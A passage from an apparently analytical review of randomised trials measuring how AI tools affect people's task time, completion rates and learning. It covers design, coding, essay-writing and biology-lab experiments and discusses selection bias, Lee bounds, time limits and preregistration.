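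A larger trial shows how much the choice of task and tool can matter. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that reproduced social science results during events in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they wished, and some had to let ChatGPT lead the work. All had seven hours for three tasks, the first of which was reproduction. Without AI, 31 of 33 teams reproduced the results, in 82 minutes on average. With ChatGPT as an assistant, 32 of 35 did so, in 93 minutes. The time ratio was 0.88, and the difference in time was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 35 teams led by ChatGPT succeeded, and they took 180 minutes.

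These averages must cover only the teams that succeeded. Of the teams led by ChatGPT, 22 never reproduced the results, and counting each of them as 420 minutes would contribute 264 minutes to that group's average, more than the reported figure. Counting every unsuccessful team as 420 minutes raises the three averages to about 102, 121 and 331 minutes. The time ratio for ChatGPT as an assistant hardly changes, from 0.88 to 0.84, because few teams failed in either arm. For teams led by ChatGPT, it drops from 0.46 to 0.31. Brodeur and colleagues avoid this problem in their graphs by using Kaplan-Meier curves, which include the unsuccessful teams.

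The lack of a time saving there doesn't contradict the ratio of 2.11. The teams had GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, not an agent that could install software and run commands by itself for an hour. The organisers had also reproduced every selected result beforehand with only minimal changes, such as correcting file paths, so there was little repair work for an assistant to speed up. In the CORE-Bench experiment, by contrast, evaluators credited the agent with helping to set up the software environment in all 25 assisted sessions.

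## Product design with an AI prototyping tool: timing only those who finish

The CORE-Bench experiment counted each unfinished attempt as taking three hours. A 2026 trial of Figma Make, an AI tool that builds prototypes of apps and websites from written instructions, left unfinished attempts out of its time comparison. Among the people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. But on the hardest task, the tool roughly doubled the share of product managers who finished, so the average times with and without it may describe different sorts of people.

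### Three tasks and a moderator's timer

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested the tool on 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan what a product should do and work with designers on it. All four authors work for Figma, which makes the tool. They hired an outside research firm, MeasuringU, to recruit participants and moderate the sessions. Every participant had at least two years of experience in their role and opened a Figma file at least once a month. The researchers randomised participants within each role, so each arm had 25 designers and 25 product managers.

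Participants had to make a mock-up of a social media app match a picture of the finished design. They did three tasks, always in the same order: convert the design to dark mode, add a "Help & Support" option to a settings menu, and create a comment panel that opens when someone clicks an icon. The unassisted group edited the design by hand. The assisted group attached the design to a prompt for Figma Make. They could send as many prompts as they liked and finish the work by hand.

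A moderator started the timer when the participant said to and stopped it after checking that the design matched the picture. The recorded times include this check, so they slightly understate the percentage saving if checking takes equally long in both arms. On the second task, the tool saved 2 minutes 52 seconds, or 27%. If one minute of every recorded time was checking, the saving in the participants' own work was 30%.

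Using an outside firm reduces the risk that Figma's interest in the result influenced the timing, but doesn't remove it. Figma's team trained the moderators and supplied the criteria for a match, and the moderators presumably knew who was using the tool. The researchers could check the timer against computer logs, but the logs can't show whether a moderator was stricter with one group.

Stewart and colleagues give no time limit for a task or a session, and they don't explain how unfinished attempts ended. Participants may have given up, or the moderator may have moved them on. With a known limit, the researchers could have calculated a restricted mean time that included everyone, but this and other survival methods are unreliable if people gave up. Because the task order was fixed, slow participants would also have had less time left for the third task if sessions had to end at a certain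 time. But participants did find that task harder, rating its ease at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 and 4.8 for the other two.

### Completion and time together

The effect of the tool differed greatly between the two roles. In the table below, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Role and task | Finished, both arms | Change in completion with the tool | Minutes saved among finishers |
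|---|---|---|---|
| Designers, dark mode | 98% | −7.0 points | −1:21 |
| Designers, settings menu | 96% | −10.9 points | 1:10 |
| Designers, comment panel | 90% | +1.6 points | 7:41* |
| Product managers, dark mode | 88% | +8.6 points | 3:13 |
| Product managers, settings menu | 86% | +12.5 points | 4:34* |
| Product managers, comment panel | 56% | +38.1 points* | 15:00* |

For both roles together, 73% finished the third task, and access to the tool raised completion by 19.9 percentage points.

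The trial has two overall savings because the tasks can be combined in two ways. Adding up the times gives a saving of 15 minutes 8 seconds out of about 56 minutes, which is 27%, or a time ratio of 1.37. Three quarters of those minutes come from the third task. Giving each task equal weight reduces the saving to 20%, a time ratio of 1.25, and this is the figure in the abstract.

Product managers saved 33% or 35% of their total time, depending on the statistical model. The estimated saving for designers was 17% in one model, which is only just significant (p = 0.049), and 8% in another, which is not significant.

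Product managers showed both the largest time saving and the largest change in completion on the third task. Only about 28 of the 50 finished it, so the 15-minute saving is based on little more than half of them.

### Why random assignment does not protect a comparison of finishers

Random assignment balances the arms only at the start, before the tool affects who finishes. Samii, Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, sort participants by whether a researcher would observe their outcome in each arm. For a timed task, this gives four groups:

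| Group | Included among assisted finishers | Included among unassisted finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Would finish either way | Yes | Yes |
| Would finish only with the tool | Yes | No |
| Would finish only without the tool | No | Yes |
| Would not finish either way | No | No |

Each arm starts with about the same share of each of the four groups. Once the researcher drops the unfinished attempts, only the first group remains in both arms.

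Stewart and colleagues don't give completion rates for each arm, but 56% of participants finished overall, and the rates differed by 38 points. With 25 product managers in each arm, that works out to roughly 75% (about 19 people) with the tool and 37% (about nine) without it. If the tool prevented nobody from finishing, about ten of the 19 assisted finishers would not have finished without it. Similar people in the unassisted arm didn't finish, so they have no completion time.

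Suppose the product managers who would finish either way need 37 minutes without the tool and 17 with it, while those who can finish only with the tool need 27. The 19 assisted finishers then average about 22 minutes. Comparing finishers gives a saving of 15 minutes, although everyone who would have finished anyway saves 20. The comparison understates their saving because the assisted average also includes the slower people who needed the tool to finish.

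The bias can also go the other way. Perhaps the people who depend on the tool hand it the whole job and finish in 17 minutes, while more skilled people correct its output by hand and take 27. The assisted average is again about 22 minutes and the apparent saving 15, but the people who would have finished without the tool save only 10. Both cases produce the same averages, so the averages can't show which one is true.

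The researchers adjusted their estimates for age, experience, industry, use of Figma and several other characteristics. This helps if those characteristics explain why some people finish and others don't, but it can't account for unrecorded differences such as patience. Some adjustments also depend on very few people. The model estimates that people who never use AI at work took 35 minutes longer in total, but they are only 2% of the sample.

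### Bounds on the saving for people who would finish either way

Economists have the same problem when they study whether job training raises wages, because only people with jobs have wages and training can affect who gets a job. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) developed a method for this problem and applied it to Job Corps, a large American training programme. The method gives a lower and an upper limit, called trimming bounds or Lee bounds, for the effect on people whose outcome the researcher would observe in either arm. The steps for the product managers' third task are as follows.

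1. Assume that access to the tool never prevents anyone from finishing. Everyone who finished without it, 37% of the unassisted arm, would then also have finished with it. Their average time is the unassisted time for the group of interest.
2. Because of random assignment, about 37% of the assisted arm also belongs to this group. But 75% of that arm finished, so the share of assisted finishers who needed the tool is (0.75 − 0.37)/0.75 = 0.51.
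3. Nobody can tell which assisted finishers these are. Remove the slowest 51% and average the rest. This is the shortest average time that the group could have had with the tool, and it gives the largest possible saving.
4. Remove the fastest 51% instead. This gives the longest average time and the smallest possible saving.

Lee proves that no narrower bounds are possible with the same data and assumptions.

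An exact calculation needs the individual times, but the published figures allow a rough one. If the raw difference between the arms was also 15 minutes, the overall average of 26 minutes 54 seconds implies averages of about 22 minutes with the tool and 37 without. The standard deviation of all the finishers' times was about 9 minutes, which falls to about 6 after removing the difference between the arms. If the assisted times follow a bell curve, the faster half averages about 17 minutes and the slower half about 27.

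The saving for product managers who would finish either way is then between 10 and 20 minutes, or 27% to 54%. These limits match the two invented cases above. The tool saves them time even in the worst case, but the range is too wide to tell whether it saves a quarter of the time or half. The bounds also leave out sampling error, which is large here. The 15-minute estimate has a standard error of about four and a half minutes, and the error for a bound is probably larger because it is based on fewer people.

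The width of the bounds depends mainly on how much completion rates differ between the arms, and much less on how many people fail to finish. In the Job Corps data, wages were missing for about 54% of people in week 90, yet the bounds on the wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. An older approach fills in missing outcomes with the highest and lowest possible values. For Job Corps wages in week 208, it gave a range from a large loss to a large gain. It doesn't work for tasks without a time limit, because they have no maximum time to fill in.

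An analyst can narrow the bounds by calculating them separately for groups of people with similar background characteristics and then combining the results. Samii and colleagues use a machine learning method to do this with many characteristics at once. With 25 product managers in each arm, there is little data to divide.

Some statisticians object to studying this group. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a paper on trials of online therapies, notes that nobody can observe whether a person would complete both treatments. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that an effect on an unknown and possibly small part of the population may be of little use for decisions. Here the group is about 37% of product managers, and a company couldn't pick them out in advance. About twice as many product managers finished the task with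 the tool, which may be its main benefit, but the time saved in this group doesn't reflect that.

However, a time saving is hard to define for someone who can finish only with the tool, because they have no completion time without it.

### When a tool might prevent people from finishing

The bounds are valid only if access to the tool never prevents anyone from finishing, which implies that completion should be no lower with the tool. In the Figma trial, designers' estimated completion rates on the first two tasks were 7.0 and 10.9 percentage points lower with the tool, but neither difference is statistically significant (standard errors of 4.9 and 5.8).

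These estimates rest on only three failures. With 50 designers, completion rates of 98% and 96% mean that one person failed the first task and two failed the second. Even if all three failures happened in the assisted arm, the raw differences would be only 4 and 8 points, so the rest of the estimated differences must come from the statistical adjustment. Still, the tool could plausibly have stopped someone who would have finished by hand, because Figma Make sometimes failed to display a design properly and participants occasionally needed extra prompts before it produced one they could edit.

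A large positive effect on completion doesn't rule this out either. If the tool enabled 12 of the 25 product managers to finish and prevented two others from finishing, the net difference would still be ten people. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the assumption requires that the treatment never moves different people in opposite directions. Lee points out that outcome data can't test this assumption.

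Samii and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, under which the effect of assistance on finishing may differ in direction between people with different characteristics. An analyst could then trim assisted finishers among the product managers and unassisted finishers among the designers. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, replaces the strict rule with a probabilistic one and adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution to keep the bounds from becoming too wide.

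Lee also describes a method that doesn't need the assumption, but it works only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%. For product managers on the third task, they add up to about 112%. A quarter of the assisted arm didn't finish, so the tool could be preventing up to 25% of product managers from finishing. About 37% of the unassisted arm finished, so at least 12%, or three people in each arm, would finish either way. The bounds would then compare the three fastest people in one arm with the three slowest in the other, which would make them almost uninformative. Nearly all designers finished the first two tasks, so there the method would trim only a few people.

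### The case for reporting finishers' times

Task Analytics' *Average Task Completion Time*, a help page for a website-testing product, explains that a failed task has no definite completion time. Averaging only the finishers' times avoids having to invent one. The average is also useful for planning, because a team that knows a product manager can do a job will want to know how long it usually takes. If completion rates are similar in the two arms and the tool prevents nobody from finishing, comparing only finishers causes little bias.

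The first limitation Stewart and colleagues list is that their time comparison includes only participants who finished. They warn that finishers may differ between the arms, particularly among product managers on the third task, and that the time saving "should be interpreted alongside the completion results".

The study could also report a time that includes everyone. About 37% of unassisted product managers finished the third task, so the researchers could compare how long it took for a quarter of each arm to finish, which is the seventh-fastest time out of 25. This assumes only that nobody who left the task unfinished would have finished sooner than that. It compares the fastest people in each arm, but without dropping anyone from the sample. The median would be more informative, but it can't be calculated because fewer than half of the unassisted arm finished.

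### The GitHub Copilot trial

Stewart and colleagues used two earlier trials of AI coding tools as a guide to sample size. Those trials show how much unfinished attempts matter when completion rates are closer together.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In 2022 they asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Timing began when a participant's copy of the starting code was created and ended when they submitted a version that passed all 12 automated tests. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, which is 55.8% less time, or a time ratio of 2.26. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader population has found a smaller effect.

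Those averages leave out more than a quarter of the participants. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post about the same trial, gives completion rates of 78% with Copilot and 70% without, or 35 of 45 people and 35 of 50. The comparison therefore includes no times for 10 assisted and 15 unassisted participants. Peng and colleagues report the difference in completion as 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 25.

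Because the completion rates are fairly close, Lee's method trims only 10% of the assisted finishers, or 3.5 of the 35. The saving can be bounded even without the individual times. Even if the fastest 10% took zero minutes, removing them would raise the assisted average to only 79 minutes, so the saving is at least 51%. All four finishers who took more than 300 minutes were in the unassisted arm, so no assisted finisher took longer than that. Removing the slowest 10% of assisted finishers therefore lowers their average to no less than 46 minutes, and the saving is at most 72%. If Copilot prevented nobody from finishing, differences in who finished can't explain the result.

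Sampling error is a bigger problem, since each arm had only 35 finishers. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to unassisted work taking 1.3 to 9 times as long. Without the four finishers who took more than 300 minutes, the unassisted average would be at most 143 minutes and the saving at most 50%. Peng and colleagues say their results hold without these four.

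The payment scheme may have contributed to the long times. Participants earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes, and the amount fell in steps to $20 after 150 minutes. After that, working more slowly didn't reduce their pay, and the clock kept running during breaks. But the study may also have understated Copilot's effect, because five people in the assisted arm started without it after failing to complete the sign-up.

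### The Google trial

Paradis and colleagues started from the Copilot trial's task when designing their own for Google engineers. They wanted a task that was closer to the company's daily work and would take no more than three hours, and they first tried it out on eight engineers.

Since only three of the 96 engineers failed to finish, Lee's method would remove just one of the 47 assisted finishers. Removing someone with the slowest possible time, 271 minutes, would raise the raw saving from 16% to 19%, and removing someone with the fastest possible time, 4 minutes, would lower it to 14%. Both changes are small compared with the sampling error in the adjusted estimate.

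| Trial | Finished with the tool | Finished without | Assisted finishers to trim | Saving among finishers | Range after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 98% | 96% | 2% | 16% | 14% to 19% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78% | 70% | 10% | 56% | 51% to 72% |
| Figma Make, product managers, third task | about 75% | about 37% | about 51% | about 40% | about 27% to 54% |

The ranges in the table leave out sampling error and assume that the tool did not stop anyone from finishing. The last row also depends on the rough reconstruction of the product managers' times.

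Dropped attempts therefore can't explain why Copilot appeared to save so much more time than Google's tools. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the confidence interval for Copilot extends down to 21%, which is also Paradis and colleagues' adjusted estimate for Google's tools. They think the main reason is that Google's engineers differ from freelancers.

Choosing a task that nearly everyone can finish almost removes the selection problem, but the trial then can't detect a tool's ability to help people do work they otherwise couldn't. In the Figma trial, that was the clearest benefit for product managers.

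Even three unfinished attempts can matter if the analysis treats them as finished. The regressions behind the 21% figure list all 96 engineers, so they apparently include the three who didn't finish. Because the clock stopped at the last interaction with the code editor, someone who gave up early would look like someone who finished quickly. The researchers expected the task to take at least 30 minutes, and they don't say whether the engineer with the shortest time, 4.4 minutes, finished it. On the logarithmic scale, one such time shifts the average of a 48-person group by about 0.06, a quarter of the estimated effect of AI.

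## Trials that stop everyone at a fixed time and count what was done

The Figma, Copilot and Google trials gave everyone the same work and measured how long it took, so anyone who didn't finish had no completion time. Researchers can instead give everyone the same amount of time and measure what they have done when it runs out. The outcome might be whether they finished, how many steps they completed or how good the result is. Everyone then has an outcome, and nobody needs to guess how long the unfinished attempts would have taken. But the time limit can determine whether a difference appears, and it can change how people work.

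### How the limit determines the difference

Take again the two arms of five people in which the tool halves every time, from 60, 90, 120, 180 and 300 minutes to 30, 45, 60, 90 and 150. The number who finish depends on when the researcher stops them:

| Time limit | Finished with the tool | Finished without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 points |
| 50 minutes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40 points |
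| 100 minutes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points |
| 200 minutes | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points |
| 300 minutes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |

The tool speeds people up by the same factor in every row. If a tool divides every time by R, the share of assisted people who finish within L minutes equals the share of unassisted people who would finish within R × L minutes. Here, four of five finish within 100 minutes with the tool, and four of five would finish within 200 minutes without it. But a trial with a single limit shows only the share of each arm that finished by that limit, which isn't enough to work out R.

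A finer measure than "finished or not" makes it less likely that everyone scores at the top or bottom of the scale. For example, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) scores people on logic puzzles by correct items per minute. In its last phase, when nobody had AI, people who had asked for AI help earlier got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask for help, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so this difference doesn't show that AI made anyone worse.

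### Learning a programming library in 35 minutes

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, the AI company, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without AI, 26 to each arm. All had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. The assisted arm had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

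All 26 assisted participants finished both tasks, but four of the 26 unassisted participants ran out of time on the second. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the average times were about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). The assisted arm averaged about 50% on the quiz and the unassisted arm about 65%, which was a significant difference (p = 0.010). Both the paper and the summary give the gap as 17%, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 percentage points.

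The limit may have hidden part of the time saving, because none of the four unfinished attempts could count as more than 35 minutes. If the unassisted average of 25 minutes includes them at 35, the other 22 people averaged about 23 minutes, the same as the assisted arm. If those four had instead needed an hour each, the unassisted average would have been almost 29 minutes, and the time ratio 1.25 instead of 1.09.

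The small sample matters at least as much. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7 minutes saved to 3 minutes lost. Shen and Tamkin chose the sample size to detect a large difference in quiz scores, 0.85 standard deviations. An equally large difference in task times would be about 7 minutes. The trial had only about an even chance of detecting a saving of 4 or 5 minutes.

The completion counts are slightly stronger evidence than the average times, though still weak. All four unfinished attempts were in the same arm, which would happen about 11% of the time if AI made no difference to who finished. This pattern would fit a tool that mainly helps the slowest people, whose times the limit cuts off.

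The quiz doesn't have this problem, because everyone took it whether or not they had finished. A time limit can still affect quiz scores indirectly, as Shen and Tamkin found when they piloted the trial with five tasks. Participants with AI completed more tasks in the time available, so they also saw more of the concepts in the quiz. The researchers cut the tasks to two to make the comparison fairer. In the main trial, the unassisted arm completed less of the work, so seeing more of the material can't explain its higher scores.

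In the last pilot, 20 people did the same two tasks with the same 35-minute limit. 60% of the unassisted participants finished, compared with 90% of the assisted ones, and the assisted group was significantly faster (p = 0.033). Screen recordings showed that several unassisted participants were stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints. In the main trial, 85% of the unassisted participants finished, and the assisted group was no longer significantly faster. Because the pilot had only 20 people, chance may explain part of the change, but AI may also have saved time mostly on problems that the hints removed.

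The averages also combine very different ways of using the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to AI took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. People chose these approaches themselves, so the differences may reflect their skill. Still, the spread in times helps explain why the average time saved was small.

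### Writing an essay in 10 or 30 minutes

A time limit can also change how people use AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this by randomising both the time limit and access to AI. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

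Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay using a set of documents. In a pilot without a limit, people took 20 minutes on average. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the session, throughout, for the last third, or never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for invented facts, writing errors and repetition.

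| Chatbot available | Score after 10 minutes | Score after 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start were the highest-scoring group when the limit was 10 minutes and the lowest-scoring group when it was 30. Zhi and colleagues conclude that early access helps under time pressure and hurts when people have enough time.

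The evidence that the effect of AI depends on the time limit is stronger than the evidence for an effect at either limit. The interaction between limit and access was significant (p < 0.001), but no group with the chatbot differed significantly from the group without it at either limit. Among groups with the same limit, essay scores differed significantly only at 10 minutes, where both groups with access from the start scored higher than the group with late access. The late-access group is a poor substitute for a group without AI, because its members had the chatbot for only the last 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and 38% of them said they used it little or not at all.

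The comparison between constant access and no access is clearer. AI added 0.7 points (±1.1) with a 10-minute limit and subtracted 1.1 points (±1.1) with a 30-minute limit, a change of 1.8 points (±1.6). These margins are based on the published standard errors. The range for the change barely excludes zero, and it isn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

These scores also show why one time ratio may not describe a tool. Suppose that unassisted scores rise in a straight line between 10 and 30 minutes. People without AI would then need about 15 minutes to reach the 3.49 points that people with constant access reach in 10, a time ratio of 1.5. But they would need only 23 minutes to reach the 4.71 points that people with constant access reach in 30, a ratio of 0.77. The two groups would score the same after about 18 minutes, and a researcher who had chosen that limit would have reported that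 AI made no difference. These figures are rough, but 18 minutes is close to the 20 that people took when nobody hurried them, which a researcher might naturally have chosen as the limit.

The participants' behaviour may explain the reversal. In the short session, people with early access most often used the chatbot to summarise the documents, which saved reading time when time was short. In the long session, those who had it from the start hardly used the extra time to develop their own ideas. Compared with the 10-minute groups, their essays contained at most 0.3 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't also given them, while the increase was 1.8 for people with late access and 2.1 for people without AI. Fu, who wrote about the study for the university, suggests that people who start with AI may not think further even when they have time.

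Other outcomes also depended on the time limit. After 10 minutes, all groups remembered the documents about equally badly. After 30 minutes, people without AI scored 2.99 out of 7 for recalling the main ideas, while those with constant access scored 2.03.

One limitation is that participants worked until the time ran out. At an office, someone who had written a good enough essay with AI after 12 minutes could move on to other work. In this experiment, saved time helped only if people spent it improving the essay, and those with constant access improved theirs less. The 30-minute result is therefore evidence about quality when everyone spends the same time, not about whether people would choose to finish sooner. Zhi and colleagues recommend that future studies test more than one time limit.

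### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Even a very long limit can be too short for the chosen outcome. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, each of the 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 156 hours in total. They worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which only nine people did.

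For each outcome, the table gives the risk ratio, which is the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The counts for individual tasks follow from the published rates and ratios.

| Outcome | Finished with AI | Finished without | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Core task 1, growing cells | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
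| Core task 2 | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core task 3 | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Separate measurement task | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The result for all three core tasks is a null result, but it is compatible with AI reducing completion by three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the unassisted rate. The interval is so wide because precision depends on how many people succeed, and not only on how many take part. If a of n assisted people and b of m unassisted people succeed, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about

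√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

The standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.65 for the whole sequence, with four and five successes in the two groups, and 0.13 for the cell-growing task, with 53 and 42. The trial's 153 participants therefore provide a precise estimate of the effect on that task but almost no information about the effect on the whole sequence.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They had assumed that 58.5% of unassisted participants would succeed at the second core task and 42% at the third, but only 18% and 12% did. The researchers calculated that, at the actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 350 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting an increase from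 6.6% to 13.2%.

Citations can easily make the trial's result sound stronger than it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published seven months later, accurately lists the trial among studies that found limited evidence of a substantial increase in capability, and it mentions the gains in intermediate progress. But readers could take "limited evidence" to mean that the increase is small, which the trial's main outcome can't show.

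The review contrasts the trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the laboratory trial, an approximate interval for the odds ratio of completing all three core tasks extends only to about 3, so an effect as large as the one on the computer tasks is unlikely. This means the rarity of the outcome can't fully explain why the two studies differ.

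### Milestones, completion dates and pooled tasks

Besides its main outcome, the laboratory trial recorded whether people reached a milestone in each task. The researchers had registered these milestones in advance as intermediate steps that were easier to reach than success. The shares who reached them with and without AI were 75% versus 64%, 29% versus 24%, and 13% versus 13% in the three core tasks, and 18% versus 9% in the measurement task. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because the milestones came late in each task and few people got that far.

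The researchers therefore also divided the four tasks into smaller steps. The assisted arm led at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps within a task build on each other. If a few more people in one arm start a task, that arm can stay ahead at every later step without any further help from AI.

An ordinal regression avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. It uses one observation per person and task, the furthest step reached, and fits

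log odds of getting beyond step k = αₖ + β × assisted

Here αₖ reflects how many people get beyond step k without AI, and β is the effect of AI, assumed to be the same at every step. The estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. This suggests a benefit, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Reaching an early step can also reflect activity more than progress. In the second core task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The AI arm also did not complete the task at a higher rate.

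Completion dates distinguish someone who finishes in the second week from someone who finishes in the seventh, which a count of completed tasks does not. In the cell-growing task, the difference in completion rates was not significant (p = 0.059), but the restricted mean time over the 53 days was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a difference of 6 days (interval 1 to 11). These are calendar days, during which people worked on several tasks at once, so the researchers treat the figure as a measure of overall efficiency. They tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a single positive result less convincing.

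Completion dates add little information for the full sequence of core tasks. The restricted mean time to finish was 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without, and the interval for the difference runs from 1.3 days faster with AI to 1.5 days slower. The interval is narrow only because about 94% of participants never finished and so were counted as taking the full 53 days. Doubling the number of unassisted finishers, with the same completion dates, would lower the unassisted average by about 1.1 days, which is within the interval.

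The researchers pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimates an effect for each task on the assumption that the effects are similar. Estimates for tasks with few successes therefore draw partly on data from the other tasks. The model also allows for some people being more skilled than others across all tasks. For a typical task, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of a benefit. The interval is much narrower than the one for the main outcome but still includes 1, which would mean no effect.

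The researchers chose this model after they saw the low completion rates, and its result depends on how similar the tasks are. The figure also describes a single task, and the effect on a whole sequence of tasks can be larger. If success on each of three tasks were independent and AI raised each success rate by a factor of 1.42, completing all three would become 2.9 times as likely. Real success rates are not independent, since the same people tend to do well throughout, so this calculation is only an illustration.

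A longer trial might have turned the assisted arm's lead in intermediate steps into more completions, or it might have let the unassisted arm catch up. The tool can also change more during a longer trial. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the last few weeks of this one, and the assisted arm could use them.

### Describing what happened or testing a prediction

Some researchers conclude that such studies should not aim for formal tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had no experience of laboratory biology. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

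On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A final laboratory test confirmed the result for only three of those four and two of those three. More time narrowed the gap, as in the invented example, and counting only confirmed results removed two of the seven finishers. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so the counts don't show what participants could do alone. With five people per arm, a gap as large as three to one would arise about half the time even if ChatGPT made no difference.

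Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for "description over power" because, they say, people differ too much in ability and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no test to be useful. They would record mistakes and successes at many points and treat observations of how people use AI as equally important. They observed problems that a completion rate would not show. An earlier version of ChatGPT that they tried repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment did not have, and some users of the later version lost time reading overly long answers.

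They also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. This would have helped in the eight-week trial, where nobody could start the third core task before succeeding at the first. Their advice to use tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, and to add obstacles such as limited time if necessary, is riskier. It works well if AI makes a big difference, because with arms the size of those in the eight-week trial, five assisted finishers and no unassisted ones would be enough for a significant result. But if AI helps only a little, hardly anyone finishes in either arm, and the result is as uninformative as that trial's main outcome. If a time limit is added, the result also may not apply to people who face no such limit.

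The eight-week trial could support several different conclusions, which is the best argument for preregistering a test. A researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report that AI slightly reduced completion, that it saved six days, or that it helped at 21 of 22 steps. Because the researchers registered the main outcome before the work began, readers know which result was planned and which came from a later search. During the study, the researchers replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers of successes, and after it ended they lowered the threshold for success in one task to a fifth of its original value. They made both changes before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't pick the test or threshold that favoured one arm.

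Descriptive results can't replace the protection of a preregistered test, particularly when a study is small enough for one person to change the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word specifies neither the study design nor the quantity to estimate. A preregistered test forces researchers to specify both, but they don't have to choose a rare outcome. They could register the furthest step reached as the main outcome, along with the ordinal model for analysing it.

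Close observation is most useful before the test. Shen and Tamkin found the syntax problem by watching recordings of a pilot, and Zhi and colleagues used four pilots to set their two time limits. The researchers who ran the eight-week trial also did pilot testing, but they still badly overestimated how many novices would finish. They now suggest larger pilots or a longer study period.

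## Open-source developers who time their own work

Researchers chose the tasks in the trials with fixed time limits, but METR has run two trials in which experienced programmers chose their own tasks, worked whenever they liked and recorded their own time. In the first, in early 2025, their logged times showed that AI slowed them down, although they believed it had sped them up. In the second, which began in August 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR decided it could not trust the result.

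### The first trial

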